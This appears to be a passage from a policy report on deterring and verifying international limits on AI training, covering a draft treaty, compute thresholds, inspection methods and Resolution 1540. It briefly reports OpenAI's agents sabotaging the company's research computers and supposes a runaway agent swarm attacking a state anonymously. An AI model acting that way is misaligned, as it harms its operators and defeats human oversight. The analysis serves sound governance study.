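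Whether threats of sabotage deter a country that hosts an AI project depends largely on who protects it. Mistral is small compared with the leading AI companies, but it is based in France, which has nuclear weapons and allies. The Gulf states have American bases on their soil, which did not prevent Iran's attacks and may have encouraged them. If one great power wanted a project to continue and another wanted it stopped, the host country could face threats from both.

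### Targets that are hard to find or frighten

A scattered training network fails several of the conditions for deterrence. Each site is small and usually legal, so no single participant crosses a visible threshold, and an attacker would have to strike homes and offices in dozens of countries, perhaps including the attacker's own. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were also far too weak to justify an attack. Police are more useful than missiles against such a network, because the people who run its central programs can be identified and found, and a participant who has lent a gaming computer for a small reward has little reason to risk prosecution.

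A terrorist group running a downloaded model on two rented servers offers even less to attack, because the servers belong to somebody else and the group can rent more. Its leaders may expect to die, or may want a violent response that brings them recruits. However, most groups care whether their plans succeed, so denial can influence even people who don't fear punishment.

With a runaway agent, even the last condition is doubtful, because nobody can be sure which losses would matter to it. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state could punish if a swarm of AIs with no clear operator attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about attribution does not help here, because a saboteur may be able to stay anonymous but still has to find its target.

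Such an agent could also set off the conflict that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Covert sabotage by a foreign government might look much like what OpenAI's own agents did to the company's research computers in July. Under MAIM, American officials would expect China to try something like it, and during a crisis they might blame Beijing before anyone had read the agents' records. Cold War strategists called a similar danger catalytic war, in which a third party tricks or drags two great powers into fighting each other. A terrorist group with a capable hacking model could deliberately try to start such a war.

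### What has worked against terrorists and their hosts

Governments have fought violent groups with no fixed base for decades, but little of that work has been carefully studied. In a 2006 review of the research, Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and only seven that evaluated a countermeasure with reasonable rigour.

Denial has the best record, but it has limits. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that aircraft hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but kidnappings and assassinations rose. In 2005 Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero analyzed terrorists separately from other hijackers, many of whom wanted to reach Cuba. The new security measures discouraged the other hijackers but had no clear effect on the terrorists. A group that cannot get a dangerous AI model may likewise turn to guns or explosives.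 That would still be an improvement if the model could have helped the group cause a pandemic.

Retaliation was less effective. In April 1986 American aircraft bombed Libya for supporting terrorism, and Enders and Sandler found that attacks on American and British targets increased soon afterwards. In 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, and a court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer. Libya handed over the suspects in 1999, after seven years of United Nations sanctions, and formally accepted responsibility in 2003. The sanctions seem to have achieved more than the air raid, although Libya had other reasons to seek better relations by then.

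The threat of punishment can also deter the people around a terrorist group. Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins of RAND argued in 2002 that governments should stop thinking of such a group as a single enemy. Its leaders may be beyond deterrence, but its bankers, suppliers and sympathisers often have businesses and families to protect. For a group that wanted AI, those people would include chip brokers, cloud resellers and the exchanges that turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash. Courts have convicted some chip smugglers, and exchanges helped freeze much of the money that North Korean hackers stole from Binance in October 2026.

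Whether pressure on a host government works depends on how firmly it rules. Boaz Atzili and Wendy Pearlman studied Israel's attempts since 1949 to make Egypt, Syria and Lebanon stop Palestinian groups from attacking across their borders. They concluded in 2012 that threats were more likely to succeed against strong regimes, which had the police, territorial control and authority to comply. Lebanon's weak government could not control the groups however hard Israel hit it. Turkey clearly succeeded against a strong regime in 1998, when it massed troops on the Syrian border and Syria expelled Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdish militant group PKK.

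Threatening a host government is fairly likely to work against a large AI project, because a country that can supply hundreds of megawatts to a data centre usually has a government that can switch it off. It is much less likely to work against a small project, such as a militia running a downloaded model in a country at war. The government there has little power over the militia, and bombing the country would probably reduce that power further.

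North Korea is a strong host state, but it also employs the hackers it hosts. It has nuclear weapons, and existing sanctions leave other states little more to threaten it with. Pressure on a host also failed in Afghanistan, where the Taliban refused to give up Osama bin Laden despite American missile strikes in 1998 and United Nations sanctions in 1999. They kept refusing until an invasion removed them from power in 2001.

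Even a willing host government needs to know what to do. Syria could satisfy Turkey by expelling one man, and Turkey could see that he had gone. But a government that promised to stop a company from training a dangerous model would have to prove that the training had stopped and had not moved to another building.

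## A treaty limiting AI training, and the projects it could miss

A government that promised to stop a dangerous training run would need a way to prove it had done so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI offer the most detailed plan for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which drafts a treaty article by article. They think superintelligence built with present methods would plausibly lead to human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades. They concede that no government is ready to sign. The draft is still useful to people who find their fears exaggerated because, as Barnett points out, slowing or steering AI development would require much the same mechanisms as halting it.

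### What the draft forbids

The United States and China would lead the treaty and form its first Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections.

The main rules depend on training compute. Anyone could use up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without permission. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with possible exemptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would cover further training of models that already exist when the treaty begins. Nobody can recall the open-weight models among these, but governments could still try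 to stop people from improving them.

The ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute, a threshold that between 50 and 100 models had passed by mid-2025. DeepSeek's V3 used about three times that amount, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold as a precaution, because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous.

Owners would have to place any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in a declared building under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. The current definition also sets a memory ceiling of 1,280 gigabytes, as Rahman recommends. Owners would keep their chips and could keep running existing models, though they might have to move a small cluster into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Three H100 servers in one building, enough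 to run the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, would exceed the limit, so a hospital could no longer run that model privately on its own premises.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on decentralised training and better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease.

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the project, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. These measures could target "a State or other actor", which includes a company or a terrorist group. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice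 and surrender or disable its large clusters first.

### How inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the inspectors' job into checking that owners are telling the truth about how they use their declared chips and checking that nobody has a large stock of undeclared ones. A cheat will try to evade whichever check is weaker, so good monitoring of known data centres is of little use if a rival can hide another one.

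For declared chips, the basic method resembles an audit. The owner of a data centre with 10,000 H100s, for example, would have to account for 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 40% of a chip's top speed, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so a gap of just over 3% in the accounts could conceal a banned run. Inspectors could narrow the gap by repeating a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, measuring the chips' power use, or recording the data that passes between chips.

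Inspectors could also make banned training impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers but not the gradients that chips exchange in ordinary training. Most of the technical methods still need years of development and testing before they could withstand a determined government. Until then, inspectors would need to visit in person. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch the chips off.

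The search for undeclared chips begins with sales records. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from those factories than hunt for secret data centres. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, but a search might find sites with more than 50,000. Satellites can spot very large sites, but Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to hide a data centre's consumption.

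Their schedule for registering existing clusters shows how the methods change with cluster size. The last column lists the methods they consider most useful to national authorities.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time allowed to register it | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 1 day | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 1,000 | 10 days | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
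| 100 | 100 days | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, police stings, watching the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, police stings, watching the black market |

For the smallest clusters, the authorities rely mostly on owners coming forward or on buyers and sellers giving themselves away.

Insiders can reveal violations that satellites miss. The draft treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Inspectors would also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, so intelligence agencies could keep track of many of them. But as Baker and colleagues note, whistleblowing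 depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A hidden frontier project would need a large staff, unlike Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work, which depended on about a dozen leaders.

A member that suspected a particular site could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. As the draft stands, the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its spies.

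### Private violators and Resolution 1540

Both studies of verification focus mainly on governments. Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars and leave weaker adversaries to later work. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly because checking smaller ones could mean intruding on people's own computers. They warn that a small operation's power use could fall within the margin of error of measurements, and that the operation might involve too few people for anyone to report it.

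That focus makes sense for a treaty between two great powers, but it leaves private violators to national police. The draft requires each government to stop banned work by anyone in its territory. Police have some advantages over foreign inspectors. They can pose as chip dealers, which would cause a diplomatic dispute if foreign inspectors did it. They can also use measures that would not stop a state. For example, chipmakers could bundle location tracking with essential security updates, and many private owners would install it. How well this works depends on whether a government has competent police and wants to use them.

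The UN Security Council imposed a similar duty for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, two months after Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology. The resolution binds every UN member, including those that never signed the relevant treaties. Governments must not help non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must make it a crime for such actors to make, acquire or use them. They must also guard dangerous materials and control exports. Japan had no law against making poison gas when Aum attacked Tokyo, and the resolution was meant to close such gaps.

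Resolution 1540 has a mixed record. All but eight of the UN's 193 members have sent the Security Council's 1540 committee at least one report on their laws. But the committee cannot inspect or punish anyone, and the laws may have little effect. Change has also been slow. Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, passed a comprehensive export-control law only in 2010. In 2016 UN investigators concluded that Islamic State had used mustard gas in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. The group controlled territory where no government could enforce the resolution. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon since 2004, but this is weak evidence that the resolution works, because none was known to have built one before then.

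A version of Resolution 1540 for AI could require every government to record chip sales, register large clusters and prosecute people who hid them. It would apply even to countries that refused to join the treaty, unless one of the Security Council's five permanent members vetoed it. But it would be harder to enforce than the original, because thousands of businesses have good reasons to buy AI chips, while hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make nerve gas. Police would have to find the few buyers who were misusing the chips.

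### What sixteen chips could train

The cluster limit is supposed to leave a hidden project too weak to break the training ban. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a well-run training program might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen chips would then do 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a year. Scher and colleagues more generously assume 50% efficiency and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

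| Limit in the draft | Time to reach it at 40% efficiency | Time on MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, above which training needs approval | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training of an existing model | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, above which training is illegal | 5 years | 2 years |

The limit therefore works fairly well against someone training a model from scratch, but much less well against someone improving a downloaded one. The extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 would take sixteen H100s about a year. Sixteen H100s do not have enough memory to train a model as large as V3 in the usual way, so a hidden group would have to start with a smaller one. Even so, it could spend a year on illegal training without owning enough chips to come under inspection.

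Better algorithms would weaken the limit further. The next table shows how much compute would have been needed when the treaty began to match what sixteen H100s could later do in a year. It uses two rates of algorithmic progress from the range Barnett reports.

| Years of progress before the run starts | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
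| 1 | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 5.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

At the slower rate of progress, a small hidden cluster could begin a year-long run after about 18 months that matched the models the treaty was meant to ban. At the faster rate, it could do so after about eight months. To keep the original level of protection at the slower rate, governments would have to lower the cluster limit from sixteen chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, at which point they would be inspecting individual computers.

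This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware, although they acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They also worry that a single discovery during the treaty could make its limits obsolete with little warning. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

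The table may exaggerate how much a small group would benefit from algorithmic improvements. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the past decade's improvements on small models and found that they explained only a fraction of the estimated gains. Much of the benefit appeared only at large scale, which suggests that progress for a group with sixteen chips has been much slower than the estimated rates. If the research restrictions worked, a hidden group would also have few new ideas to copy.

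### Which changes are hard to undo

Barnett uses the same draft treaty to identify fifteen developments that would make such controls unworkable later, and judges how easily governments could reverse each.

He considers four of them reversible: the political influence of AI companies, states' refusal to admit inspectors, a lack of will to punish violations, and tricks that defeat chip monitoring. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips, advances in decentralised training and society's growing dependence on AI. He thinks the other five would be almost impossible to undo. Two of these are better algorithms and new ways of building AI, because a method remains known once it is published. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive on its own. Deleting a dangerous model may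 not eliminate it, because ordinary training leaves copies on many different chips.

The developments also reinforce one another. Suppose a major power refuses to let inspectors see its research laboratories. Its rivals suspect a secret programme and stop enforcing their own research limits. Algorithms then improve, so training a dangerous model takes fewer chips. If smugglers have already scattered enough untracked chips, someone can secretly train that model and publish it. Nobody could undo the publication, even if a new government later let the inspectors in.

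Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or which model would be the first to cross the threshold. He therefore wants governments to act before they are sure they will need a treaty. They could track chips, keep chip factories in a few countries and station inspectors at AI companies, as the United States does at its nuclear power plants. He would also discourage direct sales of chips to small buyers and offer those buyers access to large data centres instead.

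He describes the downsides as relatively small. That is plausible for chip records, which would help catch smugglers even if no treaty followed. It is less convincing for the limits on small buyers. A university or start-up that has to rent all its computing power depends on a few large companies and on the orders those companies get from their governments. Anthropic's customers abruptly lost this kind of access in June.

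### Objections to the treaty

Putting chips in a few places and monitoring researchers could also help a government oppress its citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because a company that succeeded in building and controlling superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. Their reply will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because everyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative danger. Baker and colleagues would limit the intrusion with technology that lets inspectors run agreed tests on a model without seeing its weights or the developer's code. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic, but such systems may not yet be secure against a skilled attacker.

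Under the treaty, people would also lose whatever benefits stronger general-purpose models would have brought, though they could keep using existing models, and researchers could build specialised tools for medicine and science. If the stronger models would have led to new treatments, a halt lasting decades could lead to many deaths. Scher and colleagues do not estimate this loss. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would outweigh it, so the objection depends mostly on whether that figure is anywhere near right.

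States might refuse to join a treaty, or might later leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the START nuclear treaty of 1991 as perhaps the closest precedent. It gave the United States and the Soviet Union detailed rights to inspect each other's weapons, which shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. But such arrangements can decay. Russia and the United States extended START's last successor by five years only two days before it was due to expire, and Russia later suspended its participation, accusing the Americans of breaking the rules. Inspecting AI could be even harder, because armed forces keep chips in secret facilities that are also used for many other kinds of work.

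A country outside the treaty could shelter a private project as well as run its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Export controls could lengthen that delay. But North Korea would be an obvious candidate to stay outside the treaty, since it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

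Sceptics can also doubt that a small hidden project would ever matter. Even with tenfold progress every year, it would take more than three years before sixteen H100s could begin a year-long training run that matches Grok 4. At the threefold rate, it would take about seven. In the treaty's early years, a terrorist group would do better to download an existing model, which the treaty does not prevent.

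The doubt is less reassuring about groups that can obtain a few hundred chips, or that start from a strong open-weight model and have AI to help with the research. It also weakens over time. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could not hold back a given level of ability indefinitely, because chips become cheaper and algorithms improve. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that defenders can prepare before the same abilities reach everyone else. Scher and colleagues doubt that preparation will be enough, because at least one new technology, perhaps an engineered disease, may be much easier to attack with than to defend against. If they are right, governments would have to keep finding small clusters for as long as the danger lasted. Scher and colleagues' schedule allows two years just to register the ones that exist today.
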